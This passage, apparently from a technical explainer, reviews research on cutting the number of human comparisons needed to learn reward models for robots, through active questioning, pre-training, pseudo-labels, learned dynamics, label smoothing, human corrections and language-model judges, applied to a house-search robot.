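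The information limit alone would lead us to expect the opposite. A label with three options can carry up to 1.58 bits and takes 1.66 seconds, while a comparison without ties carries at most 1 bit and takes 7.09 seconds, so labels could in theory provide nearly seven times as much information per second. In practice, most labels are probably easy to predict, because neighbouring moments of a drive tend to get the same one. A person making a comparison also has to weigh everything in two clips, including how well the car takes a bend.

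Comparisons alone didn't make the car noticeably safer. In the last version, the person also said whether each clip was safe, and the program gave more weight to answers that depended on safety. Judging safety added less than a second per question. This car slowed down for bends and drove on the grass significantly less often, but it scored fewer points than the car trained on comparisons with ties. The mug robot's owner might likewise accept slower searches in return for fewer bumps at night. But the safety answers have to be accurate. When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified more than 15% of the answers about clips with unsafe driving, every version trained on comparisons failed.

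One person gave most of the feedback, although a second person took about as long per answer. The labels also differ from a sparse reward for finding a mug, because a moving car keeps reaching new track and so keeps earning "good". The result shows that comparisons can use human time better than labelling individual moments, but it doesn't show that they can replace a success check.

The person's driving also supplied the experience that an untrained agent would have had to find for itself. The hour of feedback doesn't include the time the researchers spent playing the game to record the 600 drives. If each drive lasted about 30 seconds, as those in the learned simulator did, the recording took about another five hours.

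## Ways to need fewer human comparisons

The smaller of PEBBLE's two budgets for opening a drawer was 25,000 comparisons, which would take a person about 49 hours at 7 seconds each. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them more carefully, by training the reward model on data that no person has judged, and by inferring preferences from other things people do, such as taking over the controls. Most of these methods need something else, such as written rewards for ten other tasks, so the number of comparisons saved can overstate the work saved.

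### Asking better questions

RUNE used disagreement among several reward models to guide exploration. Many programs also use such disagreement to choose questions for the human, picking the pairs of clips on which the models disagree most. Suppose three models predict the chance that the mug robot's owner will prefer clip A. Their predictions are 50%, 50% and 50% for one pair of clips, and 90%, 50% and 10% for another. The average is 50% for both pairs, so her answers are equally uncertain. But her answer about the first pair can't show which model is right, because all three made the same prediction. Her answer about the second supports one model and counts against another. Programs usually pick the pair with the largest standard deviation between predictions, which is 0 for the first pair and 33 percentage points for the second.

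Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a related measure, the *information gain*:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer with probability p. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for the second. Biyik and his co-authors average over many possible sets of weights for known features, where other programs average over a few neural networks. They also start both clips in a pair from the same situation, so that people can compare them easily.

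Finding the best question takes computing time, and participants in an earlier study complained about the wait. Biyik and colleagues therefore choose a batch of questions at once, which several people can answer in parallel. But the ten pairs with the highest gain might all show the robot hesitating at the same kitchen doorway, so after one answer the other nine would add little. Their main method uses a probability formula that favours batches of informative questions that differ from one another.

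People often can't judge the pairs that such rules pick. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models often looked identical. This is probably because the models soon agree about obvious pairs, such as an open door and a closed one, but keep disagreeing about pairs with nearly equal total rewards, where a small difference between models is enough to reverse the prediction. In a robot-arm task, two such clips may differ only slightly in the positions of the joints. The reward model receives those positions as exact numbers, but a person has to judge them from a few images.

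A simulated teacher compares exact rewards, so it can answer correctly however small the difference. Simulated experiments therefore probably overstate the value of choosing questions by disagreement. Hejna and Sadigh found that, even in simulation, choosing questions this way helped noticeably with opening a drawer but made no difference in some other arm tasks.

In the trials with people, participants could skip questions, and half of the questions in the arm tasks were chosen at random. The policy also trained for longer between rounds of questions. Skipped questions still counted towards the total, which makes sense because participants had to watch both clips before skipping.

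### Borrowing from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of comparisons by much more. They pre-trained the reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, then adapted it to a new one. Different tasks can share movements. An arm opening a door has to reach for a handle and pull, and opening a drawer involves much the same movements. A reward model that starts from random weights has to learn this from the owner's answers.

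They used *model-agnostic meta-learning*, a method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. If ψ stands for the starting weights, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i and L for the cross-entropy loss, the method minimises

Σᵢ L(ψ − α·∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

The expression inside the brackets, ψ − α·∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), gives the weights after one small gradient step of size α on task i. The method judges the starting weights by how well these updated weights predict the answers. Starting weights that predict moderately well for every task can therefore score worse than ones that predict badly at first but improve quickly.

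When people answer questions about the new task, the program returns to the pre-trained weights and fits them to all the answers so far. Continuing from the most recent weights worked less well, though generally better than PEBBLE.

Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six new arm tasks with a simulated teacher. They allowed 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. By their count, this is 20 times fewer than PEBBLE's largest budgets. The arm succeeded nearly every time in almost all the tasks, and it ended up as good as an arm trained on the written reward in all but pressing the button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with this few comparisons. For three tasks, half as many would have been nearly enough.

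The saving depends on 1.5 million artificial comparisons. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation. People would need about 2,900 hours to answer them all at 7 seconds each. A program produced the comparisons from written rewards, using recordings that included scripted arms doing the tasks correctly. So the method saves human answers on the eleventh task if somebody has already written rewards for ten similar ones. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that a program could also produce comparisons without written rewards, by assuming that an arm trained for a task does it better than arms trained for other tasks.

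### Trials with people and a real arm

One person can answer a hundred questions in one sitting. In the main trials, one expert who knew both the method and the tasks trained two policies with pre-training and two with PEBBLE on each task. The expert worked on all four at once. The times include any waiting for the policies to train.

| Task | Questions per policy | Time for all four policies |
|---|---|---|
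| Moving a point to a goal | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reaching for a point with a simulated arm | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Closing a window | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Closing a door | 100 | about 1 hour |

This is 9 to 11 seconds per question. Pre-training improved results on the first two tasks, and PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window. In the window and door tasks, the expert skipped fewer of the pre-trained model's questions, and more of the expert's answers agreed with the written reward. The pre-trained model had already led the arm to touch the window or door, so the clips differed in ways a person could see.

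Pre-training a reward model on earlier tasks can hinder learning on a new one, as it did with closing a door. An arm can close a door by slamming into it, which is probably why PEBBLE made real progress on this task. The pre-trained reward model gave higher rewards for going to the handle first, as many of the earlier tasks required. Hejna and Sadigh conclude that pre-training constrained the model too much here, and they expect a model trained from scratch to do better when the new task is very different from the old ones.

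Four people familiar with machine learning for robots trained policies for the reaching task, giving 48 answers per policy. All four got better results with pre-training than with PEBBLE. The method tolerated some mistakes, but performance began to fall once fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the written reward.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method on a real robot arm. They trained the policies in simulation, using comparisons from a simulated teacher instead of people, and then transferred them to the arm. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of an attempt.

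| Task | With pre-training | PEBBLE | Limit for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Pushing a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Pushing a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Pre-training helped in every row, but all the averages were outside the researchers' limit for success. Part of the error probably comes from differences between the simulator and the real arm.

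### Learning from experience that nobody has judged

Data on bad behaviour is easier to get than ten written rewards, because any untrained agent produces plenty of it. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) let an agent act at random for 50,000 steps and gave every step a *pseudo-label*, the lowest reward possible in the task. The reward model first learns to predict these pseudo-labels, so it starts out scoring random behaviour as bad without human feedback. The agent then trains for a while and tries new behaviour before people make any comparisons, so that their first comparisons don't cover the same random behaviour again.

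Muslimani and Taylor added this step to four methods, including PEBBLE and RUNE, and tested each on nine simulated walking, balancing and robot-arm tasks. With the same number of answers from a simulated teacher, the step significantly improved either the final result or the total over training in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and made no significant difference in the other 13. In three tasks where the simulated teacher gave scores instead of comparisons, the final agent did about as well as one trained on the written reward, with as few as 60 scores.

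They also tested it with 16 people, 12 of whom had a background in AI. The participants gave 40 comparisons per policy for swinging up a pendulum and 48 for swinging up a pole on a cart. In both tasks, the pseudo-labels led to significantly better results than PEBBLE alone on at least one of the two measures. Each session covered both methods, so a participant gave 80 or 96 answers in 60 to 90 minutes. At 10 seconds each, those answers would take at most 16 minutes. Participants must have spent most of the session on something else, presumably waiting for the agent to train, and asking fewer questions doesn't shorten that wait.

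Trials like this one are uncommon. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors. Of those that did, 41% included non-experts.

An agent's recordings also show what its actions lead to. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to train part of the reward model. That part learns to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action, and the reward model computes its score from the same internal description. Because the model learns from every recorded step which actions have similar outcomes, people's answers only have to teach it which outcomes are better.

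The table shows results with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. A score of 1 means the agent collected as much reward during training as one trained on the written reward. The last column gives scores for both versions of the prediction method, except in the arm tasks, where one version failed because its descriptions of different states became identical.

| Task | PEBBLE, full number of answers | PEBBLE, reduced number | With prediction, reduced number |
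|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.74 (500) | 0.21 (50) | 0.66 and 0.62 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.56 (500) | 0.38 (50) | 0.65 and 0.31 |
| Running | 0.86 (500) | 0.35 (50) | 0.63 and 0.70 |
| Pressing a button | 0.66 (10,000) | 0.37 (2,500) | 0.49 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 0.28 (10,000) | 0.15 (2,500) | 0.21 |

Metcalf and colleagues say that 50 human answers are as good as 500 if the network also learns to predict the next state. That is true of four-legged walking with the better version of their method, but in the other two movement tasks 50 answers recovered only most of the performance. The gains in the arm tasks were smaller. They think this is because an arm's successive states look so similar that the network learns little from predicting the next one.

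A program that predicts well enough can also generate clips for people to compare. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) have the robot plan by predicting the results of many action sequences, keeping those with the highest predicted reward, and repeating the process with variations on them. People compare predicted sequences from several rounds of this planning, because those from the last round tend to be too similar. The robot never has to carry out the bad sequences, which could damage it.

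Liu and colleagues also generate comparisons without asking anyone. They train a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, run it inside the learned model with different amounts of randomness added to its actions, and count the less random versions as better. However, they mainly claim to reduce how much the robot has to act in the real world, rather than how many questions people have to answer.

### Fitting a few answers without overfitting

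A reward model fitted to 100 comparisons can become far too confident. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, if the owner prefers the kitchen clip to the hallway clip, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their total rewards grows. Training never reaches a gap that is large enough. With thousands of other answers to fit, the model can't exaggerate every gap freely, but with 100 answers it nearly can. In 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, tried to limit this by softening the answers. If she picked the kitchen, the program treats the answer as 1 − ε for the kitchen and ε for the hallway, where ε is a small number. The loss is then smallest when

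R_kitchen − R_hallway = ln[(1 − ε) / ε]

The loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 when ε is 0.1 and at 4.6 when ε is 0.01, and it rises if the gap grows further. Christiano and colleagues make a slightly different assumption, that 10% of answers are random. This limits the loss from a wrong answer, but the loss from a right answer still falls as the gap widens.

The other half of the method aims to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. An agent learning how good each action is usually considers actions it has never tried, and its estimates for those can be much too high. Bai and colleagues train a second, cautious estimate that uses only actions in the agent's memory, then keep the policy close to the actions that score best under that estimate. In a running task, the agent overestimated its future reward by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

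They used a simulated teacher, which made 100 comparisons for running, pressing a button and opening a window, 200 for two-legged walking, 1,000 for four-legged walking and 4,000 for sweeping. On average, the agents reached 94% of the performance of an agent trained on the written reward, while the best earlier method reached 70% and PEBBLE 53%. For opening a window, the success rate was 65% with both changes and 10% with neither. It was 41% with only the softened answers and 50% with only the cautious estimate. Larger values of ε worked best in the tasks with few comparisons, which fits the idea that a reward model overfits less as answers accumulate.

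Bai and colleagues also reused the human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for the four-legged robot in a maze. In the large maze with recordings of random goals, *STAR* scored 48.0, slightly more than training on the sparse task reward. The transformer had scored 19.6 from the same 1,000 answers, but another recent method had already reached 47.1. Bai and colleagues claim an average improvement of 29.7% over the best earlier methods on fixed recordings, but their table shows only about 5% over the strongest one in the mazes, 3% in walking and hopping, and a slightly worse average in the arm tasks.

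In a demonstration, real people taught simulated robots to march, prowl, jump high and do a backflip, using 50 comparisons per skill. PEBBLE's backflip also took 50, so it isn't clear that this method needs fewer. All the experiments took place in simulation, and the agent received exact readings of its own state rather than camera images.

### Preferences from corrections

When someone takes the controls from a robot that is about to knock over a vase, they reveal a preference without being asked. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, record both the action that the person took and the action that the robot had proposed, and treat the person's as better. The robot also gets a sparse reward of 1 when a trained image classifier detects success. The program then trains the policy on that reward and, wherever a person has intervened, adds the loss

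β × (distance from the policy's action to the person's action − distance from it to the rejected action)

The loss is smallest when the policy copies the person or goes further in the same direction. If the person steered 2 centimetres to the left of the robot's choice, steering 3 centimetres to the left gives the same loss. The correction therefore sets the direction of the change, and the task reward can determine its size.

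β depends on the situation. In places where people have intervened, the program pushes it towards

σ(value of the person's action − value of the policy's current action)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula and the values are the critic's estimates of future reward. β is 0.5 when the two actions seem equally good, higher if the person's seems better and lower if the policy's does. In situations where nobody intervened, the program pushes β towards 0. A robot that has learned a better move than the person's is thus freer to use it.

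Mo and colleagues trained a real arm on three tasks. The table gives success rates without human help after training.

| How the method uses corrections | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As preferences, with the task reward (*OHP-RL*) | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| As actions to imitate, with the task reward | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| As extra training data, with the task reward | 98% | 36% | 16% |
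| As actions to imitate, with no task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| As preferences that train the critic, with no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |

*OHP-RL* clearly outperformed the method that imitates corrections with the ball, but only barely with the sandbag. The gap with the sandbag widened in a test with cruder corrections, where the person moved the arm away from danger instead of back onto a good path. Success fell from 68% to 52% for *OHP-RL* and from 66% to 30% for the imitation method.

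With preferences alone and no sparse reward, *OHP-RL* succeeded in only 34% of attempts at the bell task, even though it was the easiest task. The robot also started with successful demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that corrections can replace them. Mo and colleagues report that the rate of human interventions fell during training, but that rate can't be converted into a number of comparisons. They also note that learning gets harder as tasks get longer.

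### Letting a language model answer

A program can avoid asking people altogether if something else can judge the clips. *Motif* (2023) does this in NetHack, a dungeon game with sparse rewards, by having a language model compare events. The model may have learned from its training text that finding a staircase matters and walking into a wall doesn't. It still needs a description of each event that includes the relevant details, and for a robot this usually means images. Biyik and colleagues mention that researchers have also used the Bradley-Terry formula to learn rewards from the preferences of vision-language models.

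These answers take computing time instead of human time, so a program can collect as many as it needs. But collecting more answers doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, just as asking more people doesn't correct a mistake that many of them share. Comparing a small sample of the model's answers with the owner's would reveal some of these mistakes. If the model and the owner agree on 80 of 100 pairs, their true rate of agreement is probably between about 71% and 87%. The sample has to include the situations she cares about, because a model can agree with her about clips of corridors and still be wrong about a clip at the bedroom door.

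The recording test in *Promptable Behaviors* measured something close to this agreement in simulated houses. ChatGPT's weights did almost as well as weights from human comparisons, but neither did much better than guessing.

With in-context preference learning (ICPL), a language model writes several reward functions and a person chooses among them. Picking the best of six gives up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for an ordinary comparison. The candidates also start as sensible guesses, so the person needs to supply less information. However, the person can judge a reward only by the behaviour it produces, so each candidate needs its own training run. For a house-search policy, a single answer would take six long training runs. The reward must also be computable by a program, so it can't capture any part of "considerately" that the language model can't express in code.

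### Which savings would carry over to house search

None of the experiments that reduced the number of comparisons needed from people or simulated teachers changed the building between attempts. The effect is clearest in another test by Hejna and Sadigh, in which a point had to get round a barrier to a goal. With pre-training and 200 simulated comparisons, it did almost as well as with the written reward, while a method that instead learned from 200 examples of success failed. But the ten pre-training tasks had goals behind the same barrier, so the reward model could have learned the way round it before the new task began. A robot in a new house can't rely on having seen the walls before.

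Pre-training could still help if it taught facts that hold in most houses, such as that counters are worth checking. The easiest labels to get would come from a simulator that compares the robot's distances to the target, but they would share the fault of a distance reward, which penalises sensible searching in the wrong room. The recorded human searches could supply labels instead. A program could follow Hejna and Sadigh's suggestion for tasks without known rewards and, when the target is a mug, rank a person's search for a mug above a search for a sofa. These comparisons need no floor plan and no new human work. The door-closing result is a reason for caution here too, because an owner who keeps mugs somewhere unusual would have to overcome what the model had learned from where everyone else keeps theirs.

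Pseudo-labelling fits the search task badly. Muslimani and Taylor choose data whose true reward is close to the minimum, and with a sparse reward that includes every step of every failed search. If the robot walked sensibly into the kitchen and then ran out of time, the method would train the reward model to score entering a kitchen as low as bumping into a wall. It would be safer to use only recordings in which the robot never left the first room.

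Predicting what happens next would probably help a robot with movement. It could learn in one house that rolling forward brings a vase closer, which is true in every other house too. But it can't learn what is behind a closed door, so if people compared imagined searches, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, they would be judging kitchens that the program had made up. An untrained robot that circles the hallway also records little variety, and Metcalf and colleagues list repetitive recordings as a cause of overfitting.

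Softening the answers needs no extra data and makes no assumption about the layout, so it should carry over easily. The cautious estimate in *STAR* is riskier when success is rare, because it keeps the policy near actions that have gone well in the agent's memory. A robot that has never found a mug has no memory of the actions that lead to one. Bai and colleagues prove that, in a small finite environment, the cautious values match the ordinary ones if the agent has tried every action in every state, but a robot in an unfamiliar house has tried very few. This caution would be more useful after the robot had learned from demonstrations.

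Corrections can help even when the robot has never succeeded, because the owner can steer it into the kitchen and produce the first success. She can also enforce her other wishes, for example by stopping the robot at the bedroom door as soon as it turns that way, whereas randomly chosen clips might never show it there. The formula would need a small change because it measures distances between arm movements, whereas a search robot chooses among six separate actions. The owner would also have to watch the robot, which would take about 3.6 hours for 100 searches at 130 seconds each.

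Choosing better questions can't help a search in which every clip shows a hallway, but it is more promising for learning the owner's priorities. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as collisions and time taken, those features mean the same thing in every layout, so answers from one house still apply in the next. Someone would first have to add a feature for entering a bedroom where a person is asleep.
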